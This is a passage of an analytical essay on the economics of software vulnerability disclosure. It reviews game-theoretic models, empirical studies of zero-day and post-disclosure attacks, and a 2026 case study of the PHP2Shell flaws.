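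In Rescorla's model, the fix and the announcement arrive together, so the argument counts against even limited disclosure, such as reporting ordinary flaws only to the vendor, unless the vendor can fix them without revealing them.

### A game between finders

Nizovtsev and Thursby, in *Economic Analysis of Incentives to Disclose Software Vulnerabilities*, reach a more favorable conclusion about publication. They model a community of *W* well-meaning users and *B* malicious ones, any of whom may happen to find the same flaw. A well-meaning user who finds it always tells the vendor, then decides whether to also tell the public.

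If the finder publishes, every malicious user attacks one victim after a short delay. The outcry forces the vendor to issue a patch, which protects everybody at once, and the game ends. If one attack causes a loss of *C*, the finder's expected loss is ε*BC*/*W*, where ε is slightly below 1 because of the delay.

If the finder keeps quiet, the vendor has no urgent reason to act. Sooner or later somebody else finds the flaw. A malicious finder attacks in secret and goes on attacking, and further malicious finders join in over time. Suppose that no other well-meaning finder would publish either. The expected loss from silence is then

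δ*BC* / [*W*(*B* + *W*)(1 − δ)²]

Here δ is the present value of one unit of loss that falls one period later, and a period is the expected time between discoveries of the flaw. The square arises because secret attackers accumulate. If a flaw is easy to find, the periods are short, δ is close to 1, and the loss from silence becomes very large. Silence is better only when (*B* + *W*)(1 − δ)² is at least δ/ε.

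Depending on the model's parameters, all well-meaning finders publish, none do, or each publishes with some probability. They publish more when flaws are easy to find and when there are more malicious users, and less when the vendor has committed to a deadline for the fix. Nizovtsev and Thursby conclude that banning publication would be a mistake, because attacks might then last longer and do more damage in total while attracting less attention.

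*C* has dropped out of the condition. Every malicious user has the same skill and does the same harm, so a secret attack does exactly as much harm as a public one, and the game has no equivalent of the worked example's difference between 100 units and 1 unit. The game is also much too pessimistic in assuming that publication turns all the malicious users into attackers, where the worked example has 2% of the mass attackers joining, and much too optimistic in assuming that it gets everyone patched immediately after a single round of attacks. Without that instant patch, publication would look much worse. Nizovtsev and Thursby defend this simplification by citing Arora, Telang and Xu's *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, which they say reached similar results with instant and with gradual patching.

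Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* simplifies the attackers differently, by having a single hacker face users who differ from one another. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for zero-days cheaply. The bottom row of the table above follows similar reasoning, since an attacker who would have had the flaw anyway gains little from reading about it. But because the model has only one hacker, it leaves out other attackers who could learn of the flaw from publication.

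*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), a model of programmes that pay for bug reports, leaves out less skilled attackers on the grounds that they go after only minor flaws. That is reasonable for studying catastrophic losses, but it removes the people this dispute is about. *VCAO* (2026), which helps defenders decide where to look for flaws in an operating system, distinguishes advanced, opportunistic and insider attackers and gives each its own level of damage. Economists could therefore build a disclosure game with unequal attackers, and the results of the existing games depend heavily on leaving out differences between attackers.

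### The case that publication helps defenders more

The worked example may seem biased, because nobody has a patch to install before publication, and Schneier argued for publishing mainly because it makes vendors write one. Nizovtsev and Thursby cite one study in which immediate disclosure brought more attacks but also faster fixes, and another in which it slightly reduced the vendor's market value. Rescorla saw no good evidence that embarrassment makes vendors write safer software.

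Even if pressure works well, it is a better reason to publish eventually than to publish first. Suppose machines get the patch at a steady rate, with an average wait of 63 days. Mass attackers who start on the day the patch comes out do about 104,000 units of harm in total, compared with about 40,000 if withholding the details delays them by 60 days. Arora, Telang and Xu's model supports a deadline for the same broad reason, with enough time for the vendor to write a patch but not enough to neglect it.

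The delay is hard to achieve, though, because the patch itself reveals the flaw. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, and Landolt and colleagues report that the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. They propose giving defenders an earlier head start, with access to a new AI model before attackers can use it. In their simulation, attacks became more frequent as both sides received better models together, rising from 0.27 to 0.34 on the paper's scale. When only defenders had the newest model, the figure fell to 0.26. The simulation relies on success rates estimated by a panel of AI personas and includes a single adversary seeking maximum damage, so it provides little evidence of how many new attackers a release would create.

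Secrecy can also fail suddenly. Silfversten, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Economics of vulnerability disclosure*, contrast two cases. After researchers reported Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in nearly all modern computer chips, manufacturers paid mainly for repairs, and losses from attacks were small. EternalBlue went undisclosed and was later used in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. The contrast is a good argument for telling vendors, but it doesn't show that telling everyone would have been better still. The flaws also differed in many ways besides how they were handled, and two cases chosen for their contrast can't show how often secrecy fails.

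A better argument for prompt publication is that it helps defenders catch attacks already under way. People who know about a flaw can search their records for signs that it has been exploited, remove intruders and switch off the vulnerable feature while they wait for a patch. In the example, if this halves the harm that elite groups do after publication, the break-even point moves only from 91% to 90%, because most of the new harm comes from mass attackers. If it halves the harm from both groups, the break-even point falls to 83%. Detection helps most when an elite group has been inside valuable networks for a long time, so evidence of current exploitation is a strong reason to publish quickly. Without such evidence, the benefit depends on a guess that an attack is under way.

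Publication may also improve future software, because programmers learn from published mistakes. A monthly calculation leaves out this benefit. *Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, offers some support for the idea that fixing flaws is worthwhile. It covers seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system, and reports strong statistical evidence that flaw reports decreased over time, where Rescorla had found almost none. Of the reported flaws, 62% had been present since the start of the study. These findings suggest that people can deplete the flaws in a stable body of code, although OpenBSD is only one program, and the fixes alone could have caused the decrease, without the publicity.

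Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) takes a position between the two, arguing that disclosure improves particular programs and the way people write software but does not noticeably reduce the total number of flaws in the world. Rescorla concedes much of this, since he applies his argument to routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw and exempts research into new kinds. Publishing a few months later should also keep most of the educational value, so that value is a weak reason to publish before a patch exists.

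Because of AI, the old data on depletion may no longer apply. According to Landolt and colleagues, Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release. If AI has made rediscovery more common, *p*<sub>r</sub> is higher and Rescorla's test favours disclosure more often. But defenders also have to fix flaws as fast as they are found. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models organisations whose backlogs of unpatched flaws grow because staff can't test and install patches quickly enough, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) also emphasises the speed of repair. A team that could patch 91% of its machines after one announcement may patch a far smaller share after a hundred.

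*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) argues for openness using a model in which hackers differ in skill and motive and choose which system to examine. A closed system is harder to examine, so it attracts mainly people who expect a large reward, and exploiting or selling a flaw generally pays better than reporting it. In the model, when there are enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw if the system is closed than if it is open.

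This is an advantage of openness that simpler models miss. But Park and Park compare systems open to scrutiny with systems closed to it, and they measure security by who finds a flaw first, not by how many people exploit it afterwards. A company could open its code to every researcher and still ask them to hold back the details of a flaw until its customers have patched it.

The hardest number to defend in the worked example is the 100 units of harm per elite target. Nobody knows how to compare a stolen weapons design or an exposed informant with an emptied bank account, and victims of espionage may never learn that they were victims. A higher estimate strengthens the case for publication. If an elite attack does 500 units of harm per target, publication breaks even when 80% of targets install the patch. However high the estimate, the break-even point never falls below 70%, because publication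 also raises the number of elite groups using the flaw from three to ten. If the other seven would ignore a published flaw and rely on secrets of their own, that minimum disappears, and a high enough estimate would justify publication even if only a small share of targets ever installed the patch.

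## How attacks change after disclosure

The worked example assumed that publication would bring in 2% of the mass attackers. Nobody has measured that share, but researchers have measured how the volume of attacks changes once a flaw is public. The two best-known results seem to contradict each other. One is that attacks rise by up to 100,000 times after disclosure, and the other is that full disclosure does not change the total number of attacks.

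### Eighteen secrets on eleven million computers

Zero-day attacks are hard to study while they are happening because nobody knows what to look for. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, therefore searched old records. Since February 2008, the antivirus company Symantec had logged the programs that consenting customers downloaded, including harmless ones. The log covered 11 million computers and about 300 million different files. A malicious program that nobody recognised in 2008 was therefore still in the log years later, when Symantec knew what it was.

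Bilge and Dumitras started with publicly catalogued flaws in Windows and Windows software. They used Symantec's descriptions to find the malware that exploited each flaw, and collected the digital fingerprints of the files that Symantec's products had detected as that malware. Then they searched the download log for those fingerprints. If a matching file had reached a computer before the flaw became public, they counted the flaw as a zero-day.

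*Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* identified 18 zero-day vulnerabilities, 11 of which were new to the public record. Attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a median of eight months and a range of 19 days to 30 months. Dumitraș treats all these durations as lower bounds because an attack may have begun before the log first recorded it. The 312-day average is far shorter than Ablon and Bogart's 6.9 years, but it is measured from the first visible attack rather than from the discovery of the flaw, and it covers only flaws that were eventually disclosed.

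The number of computers matters more here than the number of days, so this table groups the 18 flaws by how many computers in the log the attackers had reached before disclosure.

| Computers reached before disclosure | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 or 3 | 4 |
| 12 to 32 | 6 |
| 102 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 1 |
| 450,000 | 1 |
| 1.5 million | 1 |

Fifteen of the flaws affected at most 102 machines each, and together they account for 236 machines out of 11 million. Bilge and Dumitras say that these flaws affected fewer than 1,000 machines, which is true but understates how few were affected.

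The three exceptions deserve some suspicion. Conficker and four other worms exploited the flaw in the 450,000 row, and Bilge and Dumitras date the first attack to February 2008. But security companies first reported Conficker in November 2008, a month after the flaw became public. Their method matches a flaw to every file that Symantec labelled with a worm's name, so it could have picked up older or mislabelled files that never used the flaw. The 1.5 million figure, for a flaw that Stuxnet exploited, also combines several kinds of malware. If these large counts are wrong, hidden use was even narrower than the table suggests.

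Bilge and Dumitras (2013) acknowledge in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* that the method also missed about eight zero-days a year that Symantec's own analysts had listed. Some were used against a few chosen organisations, and a log of mostly ordinary customers would rarely include such attacks. Others worked through web pages or documents. The 18 are therefore not a fair sample of all zero-days.

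These cases are a fair test of the argument that "attackers already know it", because at least one attacker knew about each of them before disclosure. If most other attackers had also known, disclosure should have changed very little.

### How much of the increase is real

Attacks on these flaws increased by a factor of between 2 and 100,000 after disclosure, according to Bilge and Dumitras. Their abstract gives only the upper end, "up to 5 orders of magnitude", and the chart that the range comes from labels only six of the 18 flaws. The typical increase could be much smaller than the upper figure.

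Some of the increase also comes from a change in how attacks were counted. Before disclosure, an attack was a download of a file that somebody later recognised as malicious, while after disclosure it was a detection by Symantec's antivirus software, recorded in a different log. The download log held only programs, but the antivirus log also held infected documents. Many exploits of the period travelled inside PDF and Office files, so an attack of that kind could be left out of the count the day before disclosure and included the day after.

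New detection signatures have a similar effect. A signature is a pattern that antivirus software uses to recognise malware. Once a flaw is public, Symantec can write a signature for anything that tries to exploit it, and its products start to detect attacks they would have missed a week earlier. Researchers can use the download log to find earlier attacks, but only those that used exact copies of files Symantec detected later. If an attacker used one version of a file in 2008 and switched to another in 2010, the count would miss the 2008 attack.

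Some errors go in the other direction. The antivirus log began only in December 2009, when nine of the 18 flaws were already public, so it has no data from the first weeks after their disclosure. It also covered 9 million computers, while the download log covered 11 million.

Only an extreme undercount of hidden attacks could explain the largest increases. If the log recorded only one hidden attack in a hundred, correcting for the rest would reduce the largest increase from 100,000 times to 1,000 times, but it would turn the smallest, a doubling, into a 98% decline. The data are therefore good evidence that attacks on some flaws rose sharply after disclosure, but poor evidence that attacks on all of them did.

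A large multiple is also easier to reach when the count starts at one or two machines. A flaw that attackers have already used on 1.5 million of the 11 million computers can spread to at most about seven times as many. Small starting counts therefore call for some caution in reading the multiples, but the pattern also fits the model, because a secret guarded more closely by a few attackers leaves more room for others to join in.

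Bilge and Dumitras separately counted malware variants, meaning distinct files that exploit the flaw. They give the change as a factor of 183 to 85,000 in one place and as 183 to 85,000 additional variants a day in another, which are different measures. Either way, variants are a bad measure of how many people are attacking. Malware authors use software that repackages the same program repeatedly, giving each copy a new fingerprint so that antivirus products miss it. One gang can produce thousands of variants this way without writing a new exploit.

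Bilge and Dumitras doubted that repackaging alone could explain such a large rise. They thought it more likely that other malware authors had copied exploits known to work. That is plausible, and several worms did use the Stuxnet flaw. But the two didn't measure how much of the rise came from copying, and a tool that makes a new file for every victim could produce about as many variants as attacks.

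Neither count measures the number of attackers, which is what the dispute is about. One person can attack a million machines with a single worm. The figures are consistent with many new attackers, or with the original attackers attacking more targets once the vulnerability was public. Both probably happened. An attacker who used a zero-day sparingly to keep it secret no longer has that reason for restraint once the patch is out.

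Disclosure also isn't random, which weakens the before-and-after comparison. Attackers who get careless or greedy are more likely to be caught, and then the flaw becomes public. In those cases the attacks were already spreading, so some of the later rise would have happened anyway.

### Full disclosure against limited disclosure

Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) avoids part of this problem by comparing attacks on flaws revealed through full disclosure with attacks on flaws revealed through limited disclosure. Under full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached a larger share of potential targets, but the total volume of attacks was the same.

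The last finding is weaker support for full disclosure than it seems, because an attack does more damage when fewer people have patched. Suppose that the patch is released with the announcement and that machines install it at a steady rate, with the 63-day average wait used earlier. On day 5, 92% of machines are still vulnerable, compared with 57% on day 35. Moving an attack from day 35 to day 5 therefore makes it about 60% more damaging, even though the number of attacks stays the same. If full disclosure comes before there is a patch, every machine is vulnerable and the difference is larger.

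The same number of attacks can also do more harm when spread across more targets. A company that has already been broken into may lose little from a second attack, while one that attackers would otherwise have missed loses a great deal.

Full disclosure also had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may choose these periods because security staff are stretched. The same pattern could appear without planning by attackers if overworked staff took longer to fix the flaws. Both explanations are worrying in 2026, because AI has led to large numbers of flaws being reported nearly every month.

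Finders choose how to disclose a flaw, so the method is not random. Someone may publish every detail because the vendor ignored a report, or because the flaw is striking enough to make the finder well known. Flaws like that might attract early attacks however they were disclosed.

Even so, the result doesn't conflict with the enormous increases in the Symantec data. If attackers used a secret flaw ten times a month, and then 100,000 times in the two years after it became public, however it was disclosed, Bilge and Dumitras would record a huge rise. But Mitra and Ransbotham would record no difference in volume, because both kinds of flaw they compare end up public.

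Both sides of the debate can misuse these findings. Bilge and Dumitras offer theirs as new data on full disclosure, but they date disclosure from the day a flaw became public by any route, including an ordinary vendor announcement, so their figures can't show that full disclosure is worse than limited disclosure. If defenders of full disclosure argue that the total number of attacks is the same, they show only that it brings no more attacks than another way of making a flaw public, because the comparison includes no flaws that stayed secret.

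An earlier study by Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), suggests why the two routes end up so close. When a vendor patched a flaw that nobody had publicised, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. When the flaw was already public, patching it reduced attacks. This pattern fits the idea that attackers learn from the patch itself. If they now need only hours to do so, as Landolt and colleagues report, most of the value of limited disclosure lies in the weeks before the patch comes out, when the vendor is writing it and few people know the flaw exists.

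### What an early first attack means

Security companies often measure the danger by how many exploited flaws came under attack on or before the day they became public. Such attacks are common, although Google's yearly counts of zero-days showed no steady trend from 2023 to 2025. But a flaw enters these counts as soon as investigators find one early attack, so a flaw that spies used against three embassies counts as much as one that thieves used against a million home computers.

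In the Symantec data, attackers exploited all 18 flaws before publication, and they had reached 32 computers or fewer with 14 of them.

A rise in the percentage of exploited flaws that are attacked by publication day is also ambiguous. It could mean that elite attackers are using more secrets, or that mass attackers are losing interest in old flaws. Suppose attackers exploit 100 flaws in a year and start on 25 of them by publication day. The next year they again start early on 25, but they ignore more of the published flaws and exploit only 75 in all. The share attacked early rises from 25% to 33%, though the number attacked early is still 25.

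The measured delay after disclosure also depends on whether it ends when somebody writes an exploit or when somebody uses one. Bilge and Dumitras cite an analysis by Stefan Frei of flaws from 2000 to 2007, in which 94% of the exploits in public archives appeared within 30 days of disclosure. In their own data on files found on real computers, attackers began exploiting only 42% of the flaws within 30 days, excluding zero-days and flaws that nobody exploited. The two percentages cover different years and different sets of flaws, so the gap between them is only approximate. Still, much of the code in such archives is a demonstration that nobody ever uses in an attack, so the publication of an exploit within 30 days doesn't show that attacks began that soon.

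Attackers who expect a disclosure also adjust to its date. In the 2011 campaign that hit the security company RSA, somebody sent the same exploit file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public. Bilge and Dumitras interpret this as an attempt to use the exploit as much as possible before it lost its value. An attack just before publication may therefore be a consequence of the coming publication, though even this hurried campaign was far smaller than a mass attack.

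Early attacks sometimes grow into mass attacks within days, as happened with ProxyLogon and Log4Shell. The Witty worm of 2004 began spreading less than 48 hours after disclosure. But the date of the first attack doesn't predict which flaws will lead to mass attacks.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers, the PHP Foundation, fixed two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take over a server. According to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026), researchers had found worrying bugs in PHP in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security firm Calif used AI to help build working exploits. Disclosure was limited at first. The finders told the foundation, and the largest web hosts were to get the patches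 before their general release on 21 October.

Some information about the flaws came out a day early, on 20 October, when a pseudonymous user posted it on the forum Hacker News. Public bodies in France and the Netherlands took websites offline while they waited for the patch. At least one attacker seems to have known about the flaws already. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that one of Amazon's honeypots, which are decoy machines that record attacks, logged an attempt on 17 October. Nobody has established how that attacker got the information. More attempts came in the early hours of 21 October, and differences between them suggested several attackers.

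Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attack attempts in the ten hours before the patches came out and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after. The count reached hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions soon after that. This is roughly a thousandfold rise in a day, which is well inside Bilge and Dumitras's range, and it doesn't depend on comparing a download log with an antivirus log.

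Nearly all of those attempts seem to have failed. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 October, German, Dutch and Japanese officials said they knew of none that had worked. The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency. Amazon's researchers were meanwhile warning of broad exploitation "in the wild". Both statements can be true if Amazon meant attempted attacks and the officials meant successful ones.

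SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that there was still no known mass exploitation by 26 October. Palo Alto Networks had retracted a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, had recorded 35 successful break-ins, but only on decoy servers that Karimi had made easy to exploit.

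Another set of honeypots, run by a laboratory in Delft, had received more than 50,000 requests from more than 600 addresses, and 171 of those addresses had gone beyond probing and were sending code. That averages about 80 requests per address, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of the number of attackers. The number of addresses gives only a rough idea, since one person can use many of them and some surely belonged to researchers. Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr described the whole industry as throwing its AI budgets at the flaws that week.

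Many of the attempts failed because the flaws were hard to exploit and the people who had managed it kept their work private. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) noted on the day of the release that exploits in public repositories varied in effectiveness. Five days later, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria thought none of the public ones worked, while Calif and another firm, Trail of Bits, had working exploits they had not released. Mass attackers knew the flaws existed and could study the patch, but nobody had yet given them a reliable tool.

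The PHP case suggests that patches don't always become exploits within hours. PHP's source code is public, the reward for success was enormous, and everyone could ask an AI model for help, yet after five days there was still no public exploit that worked reliably on ordinary servers. Some attackers may have had one and kept quiet, and Sanabria cites research suggesting that public exploit code is a bad guide to what criminals have. But a criminal who could break into most of the world's websites would probably be noticed soon.

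The first serious victims came to light at the end of the month. Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security company Dream described a suspected Chinese campaign that had broken into servers affiliated with the US government. The attackers had built their own version of the exploit for Palo Alto Networks firewalls and combined it with a second flaw to get full control. Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, describes the campaign as AI-enabled, with about two dozen targets. GreyNoise, another security company, had seen at least six successful exploitations by 29 October.

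So in the first nine days the flaws seem to have been most useful to attackers who could build their own exploit. The worked example accounted for this by assuming that the seven elite groups that hadn't known about the flaw would start using it after publication. It also assumed that 2% of the mass attackers would join them. That looks far too high for those nine days if it counts only attackers who succeeded, but more reasonable if it includes those who tried and failed.

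This case doesn't show that publishing the details is safe. The largest hosts had their patches early, other organisations shut down their sites, and the people with working exploits kept them private. Whittaker largely credits the months of coordinated disclosure, but also says that everyone got lucky because the flaws were so difficult to exploit. We can't tell from one case how much each of these factors mattered. The outcome might have been much worse if the flaw had been easier to exploit, or if someone had posted a working exploit along with the leak.

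The opposite lesson, that the alarm was overblown, has the same problem, because the alarm led people to patch quickly, which partly explains why there were few victims. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking on 3 December whether the industry had overreacted, which suggests that no wave of mass break-ins had followed in November.

The risk has also continued since the emergency. On 23 November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported another PHP flaw that reopened the same line of attack. The foundation patches only version 8.2 and later, and many servers run older versions. A server running PHP 7 won't get a patch unless its owner upgrades, whereas the worked example assumed that every machine eventually gets one. A mass attacker who gets a working exploit a year from now will therefore still find machines to use it on.

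## Why most attackers ignore most published vulnerabilities

Most published vulnerabilities draw no attacks that anybody notices, unlike the PHP flaws, which drew millions of attempts in a day. This is the main challenge to the view that publication helps all attackers, because if mass attackers leave nearly all public knowledge unused, most publications help very few of them.

### How few flaws come under attack

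Allodi and colleagues, drawing on studies from 2014, estimated that web attackers used about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases, or 0.2%. Earlier work that Allodi summarises found that, for most kinds of software, a tenth of the vulnerabilities accounted for 90% of the attacks on about a million internet users. Allodi also cites a much higher estimate, that attackers exploit about 15% of disclosed flaws. That estimate is probably higher because it includes flaws that attackers rarely used.

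The nearest recent equivalent comes from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number of flaws published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

The 1.4% is only a rough guide to what mass attackers do. Many of the 495 flaws are old, so the percentage isn't the share of new flaws that attackers took up. The count also includes flaws that only spies used, and it misses attacks that nobody caught. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) has only 239 exploited flaws for the same six months, and 82 from the US government's list. The share fell from 1.9% because the number of published flaws grew. The number of exploited flaws also rose. VulnCheck counted 884 newly exploited flaws in all of 2025, an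 average of 442 per half-year, compared with 495 in these six months.

Attackers don't use most flaws, even when exploit code exists. VulnCheck's *Real World Exploit Report* (2026) found more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the flaws catalogued in 2025. About 422 of the flaws newly exploited that year had 2025 catalogue numbers. If all 422 were among the 10,480, attackers were seen using about 4% of the flaws that had exploits. Some of the recent AI-generated exploit code doesn't work, and the share would be higher if non-working code were left out.

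Attackers are also slow. They first exploited 304 of the 495 flaws more than a month after publication, and 148 of those more than a year after, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). The delay is longer for connected devices such as cameras and home routers. *From Disclosure to Exploitation* (Al Alsadi, 2025) examined over 17,000 samples of malware for such devices and found that the malware targeted only a handful of flaws, on average 29 months after disclosure. So attackers will later exploit some of the flaws they ignore today.

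In the worked example, 2% of mass attackers used the flaw. If that happens with only 1.4% of flaws, and mass attackers ignore the rest, the average published flaw causes 700 units of mass harm a month instead of 50,000, and publication breaks even when 71% of targets have the patch instead of 91%.

That strengthens the case for publishing on average, but a researcher has to decide about one particular flaw. Al Alsadi found that attackers who target connected devices prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, affect widely used products and are hard to patch. The average offers little reassurance to a researcher who has found a flaw like that.

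### A model of attackers who avoid work

Allodi and colleagues argue that attackers leave most published vulnerabilities unused because building a reliable exploit takes a lot of work, while running an old one takes little. Their work-averse attackers therefore put off replacing an exploit that still makes money.

In their model, the attacker already exploits a set of flaws, *V*, and is thinking about adding a new one, *v*. The attacker adopts the new exploit at time

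*T*<sup>★</sup> = (1/δ) × ln[ *C*/*r* − (δ/(λ + δ)) × (θ<sub>V∪v</sub> − θ<sub>V</sub>) × *N* ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *T*<sup>★</sup> | Time from the start of the old campaign to the adoption of the new exploit |
| *C* | One-off cost of building the new exploit |
| *r* | Revenue per year from one machine within reach |
| *N* | Total number of machines |
| θ<sub>V</sub> | Share of machines open to the exploits the attacker already has |
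| θ<sub>V∪v</sub> | Share open to attack once the attacker adds the new exploit |
| λ | Yearly rate at which patches and antivirus updates put machines out of reach |
| δ | Yearly rate at which the attacker discounts future money |

The term (θ<sub>V∪v</sub> − θ<sub>V</sub>) × *N*, or *M* for short, is the number of machines that only the new exploit can reach. The formula applies only if the expression in square brackets is at least 1. Otherwise the attacker adopts the new exploit at once.

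Suppose *M* is 10,000, δ is 0.2 and λ is 1.5, which means that about 78% of machines drop out of reach within a year. Waiting then pays only if the exploit costs more than a year's revenue from about 1,177 machines. The wait changes abruptly near that threshold. If the exploit costs a year's revenue from 1,200 machines, the formula gives a wait of nearly 16 years, but if it costs 2% less, the formula gives no wait.

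The result is suspiciously sensitive, and its derivation contains a mistake. The proof appears in an earlier version of Allodi, Massacci and Williams's *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*. Putting off the exploit for a year saves a year's interest on its cost but loses a year's interest on the money it would have earned. The discount rate δ multiplies both amounts, so it should cancel out, but in the proof it disappears from the cost and stays in the revenue.

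With the mistake corrected, waiting is more profitable only if *C* is greater than *rM*/(λ + δ), which in the example is a year's revenue from about 5,882 machines rather than 1,177. The corrected threshold is the most that the exploit could earn, in today's money, before owners patch the machines. An attacker who used the published threshold would shelve an exploit that could earn nearly five times its cost.

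Above the corrected threshold, the exploit never earns back its cost, so an attacker who wants money should never build it. In the published proof, too, an attacker above the proof's own threshold postpones indefinitely. To get a finite waiting time, the proof adds a rule that the attacker acts once the gain from further waiting falls to one machine's revenue. An attacker seems to have no reason to follow this rule, since the exploit would still lose money.

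The old exploits also don't affect the decision to add a new one, because they earn the same either way. So the mathematics leaves out the most intuitive part of the explanation, that attackers look for new tools when the old ones become less effective.

Under the rule that remains, an attacker builds an exploit if it costs less than *rM*/(λ + δ). This still favours cheap exploits for widely used software. It also predicts that mass attackers will use only one exploit per software version, because a second one reaches hardly any new machines. A modest fall in cost can still change behaviour suddenly, because an attacker who would never pay the revenue from 5,900 machines for an exploit would immediately pay the revenue from 5,800.

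A small change to the model produces a more sensible delay. In the original, anyone who has fixed the old flaw is also safe from the new one. If the new exploit works on those machines too, the attacker can win back more of them by waiting. Suppose 10,000 machines are all open to the old exploit at first, and a new exploit costs as much as 2,941 machines earn the attacker in a year. The new exploit pays for itself once the owners of 5,000 machines have fixed the old flaw, which takes about 169 days. If it is 10% cheaper, it pays for itself after 145 days, and if it is 90% cheaper, after 12. Under this assumption, new attacks come gradually sooner as exploits get cheaper.

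### The test on Symantec's data

Allodi and colleagues tested their predictions on attack records from more than a million computers running Symantec's products, with up to three years of attacks for each. They compared pairs of attacks on the same machine. They expected the second attack to use the same flaw as the first most often, a different flaw in another version of the same software less often, and a different flaw in the same version least often.

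In every category of software, attackers mostly reused the same flaw. If a machine was attacked again within about 800 days, the second attack was more likely to use the old flaw than a new one. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% of second attacks used the same exploit as the first.

The rest of the predicted order held for browser plug-ins. There were no attacks on new flaws in productivity software. The results for servers were mixed, with the two kinds of new attack too close to rank. Internet Explorer seemed to contradict the prediction only because of a single pair of flaws in version 7. The exploit for one was essentially a rearrangement of the exploit for the other, with the variable names changed, so having both took almost no extra work.

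The statistical model built on these comparisons is weaker evidence. Its coefficients had the predicted signs, but the variables from the theory explained less than 2% of the variation in how many machines came under attack. Adding each machine's location, history and usual level of attack raised this to 13%. One coefficient is meant to measure λ, the rate at which machines drop out of reach, and its estimated size implies that half of them would still be vulnerable after more than seven years. But Allodi and colleagues cite research in which patching 90% of machines took somewhat more than six months, so the coefficient must be measuring something other than λ.

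The evidence also only partly supports the claim that mass attackers stick to easy flaws. They seem to avoid the hardest ones, since fewer than 1% of the attack pairs ended with a flaw that the standard rating system calls highly complex to exploit. But about 66% ended with a flaw of medium complexity, twice as many as ended with an easy one.

The researchers collected these data in July 2013, and mass attackers' targets have changed much since then. Plug-ins such as Flash made up 90% of the pairs, and servers about 2%. In the first half of 2026, a third of the newly exploited flaws were in systems for managing websites, and many others were in network equipment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). Servers are probably the closest match to current targets, and the 2013 results for them were mixed.

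Some of the repetition may not have been deliberate. A worm such as Conficker keeps sending the same exploit for years, even if its authors have lost interest. Allodi and colleagues doubt that there was a shortage of people who could write exploits, because several sellers competed in the criminal markets. But Allodi found only a few vendors of exploit kits, the most popular product in the Russian market, so a shortage of skilled suppliers remains quite plausible, and it would produce much the same data as attackers' dislike of work.

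### Packaging as the bottleneck

Both explanations imply that mass attackers need more than knowledge of a flaw. Descriptions of tens of thousands of flaws are free to read, but most of these attackers lack packaging, meaning a tool that somebody has already built from that knowledge. In *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, the first version of this research, Allodi and Massacci concluded that when new exploits arrive depends on how fast users update their software, rather than on knowledge of the vulnerability. That could also help explain why Mitra and Ransbotham found equal volumes of attacks under full and limited disclosure.

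Exploit kits are the clearest example. A kit contained at most ten to twelve exploits, out of tens of thousands of known flaws, yet customers wanted kits far more than standalone exploits. In the market that Allodi watched, the average advertisement for a kit drew about ten times as many replies. Kit prices were falling while standalone prices rose. The exploits in kits were mostly old, but a renter who wants to infect a few thousand computers, no matter whose, only needs something that works on enough machines, together with the rest of the attack.

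Mirai, the malware that hijacked over half a million connected devices in 2016, needed no secret knowledge either. Al Alsadi recounts that it began by trying simple default passwords, and that many variants followed the release of its source code. Anyone could already look up a camera's default password, but the source code gave them a working program for taking over thousands of cameras.

Researchers sometimes do part of the packaging themselves. Al Alsadi interviewed 16 people who write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real, and describes them as gatekeepers who help make flaws exploitable. Their decisions to publish depended on their motives, their ethics and how vendors treated them. Publishing a reliable exploit plausibly helps mass attackers much more than publishing a description does. But most proof-of-concept code also goes unused, so attackers evidently still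 have a lot of work to do after it is published.

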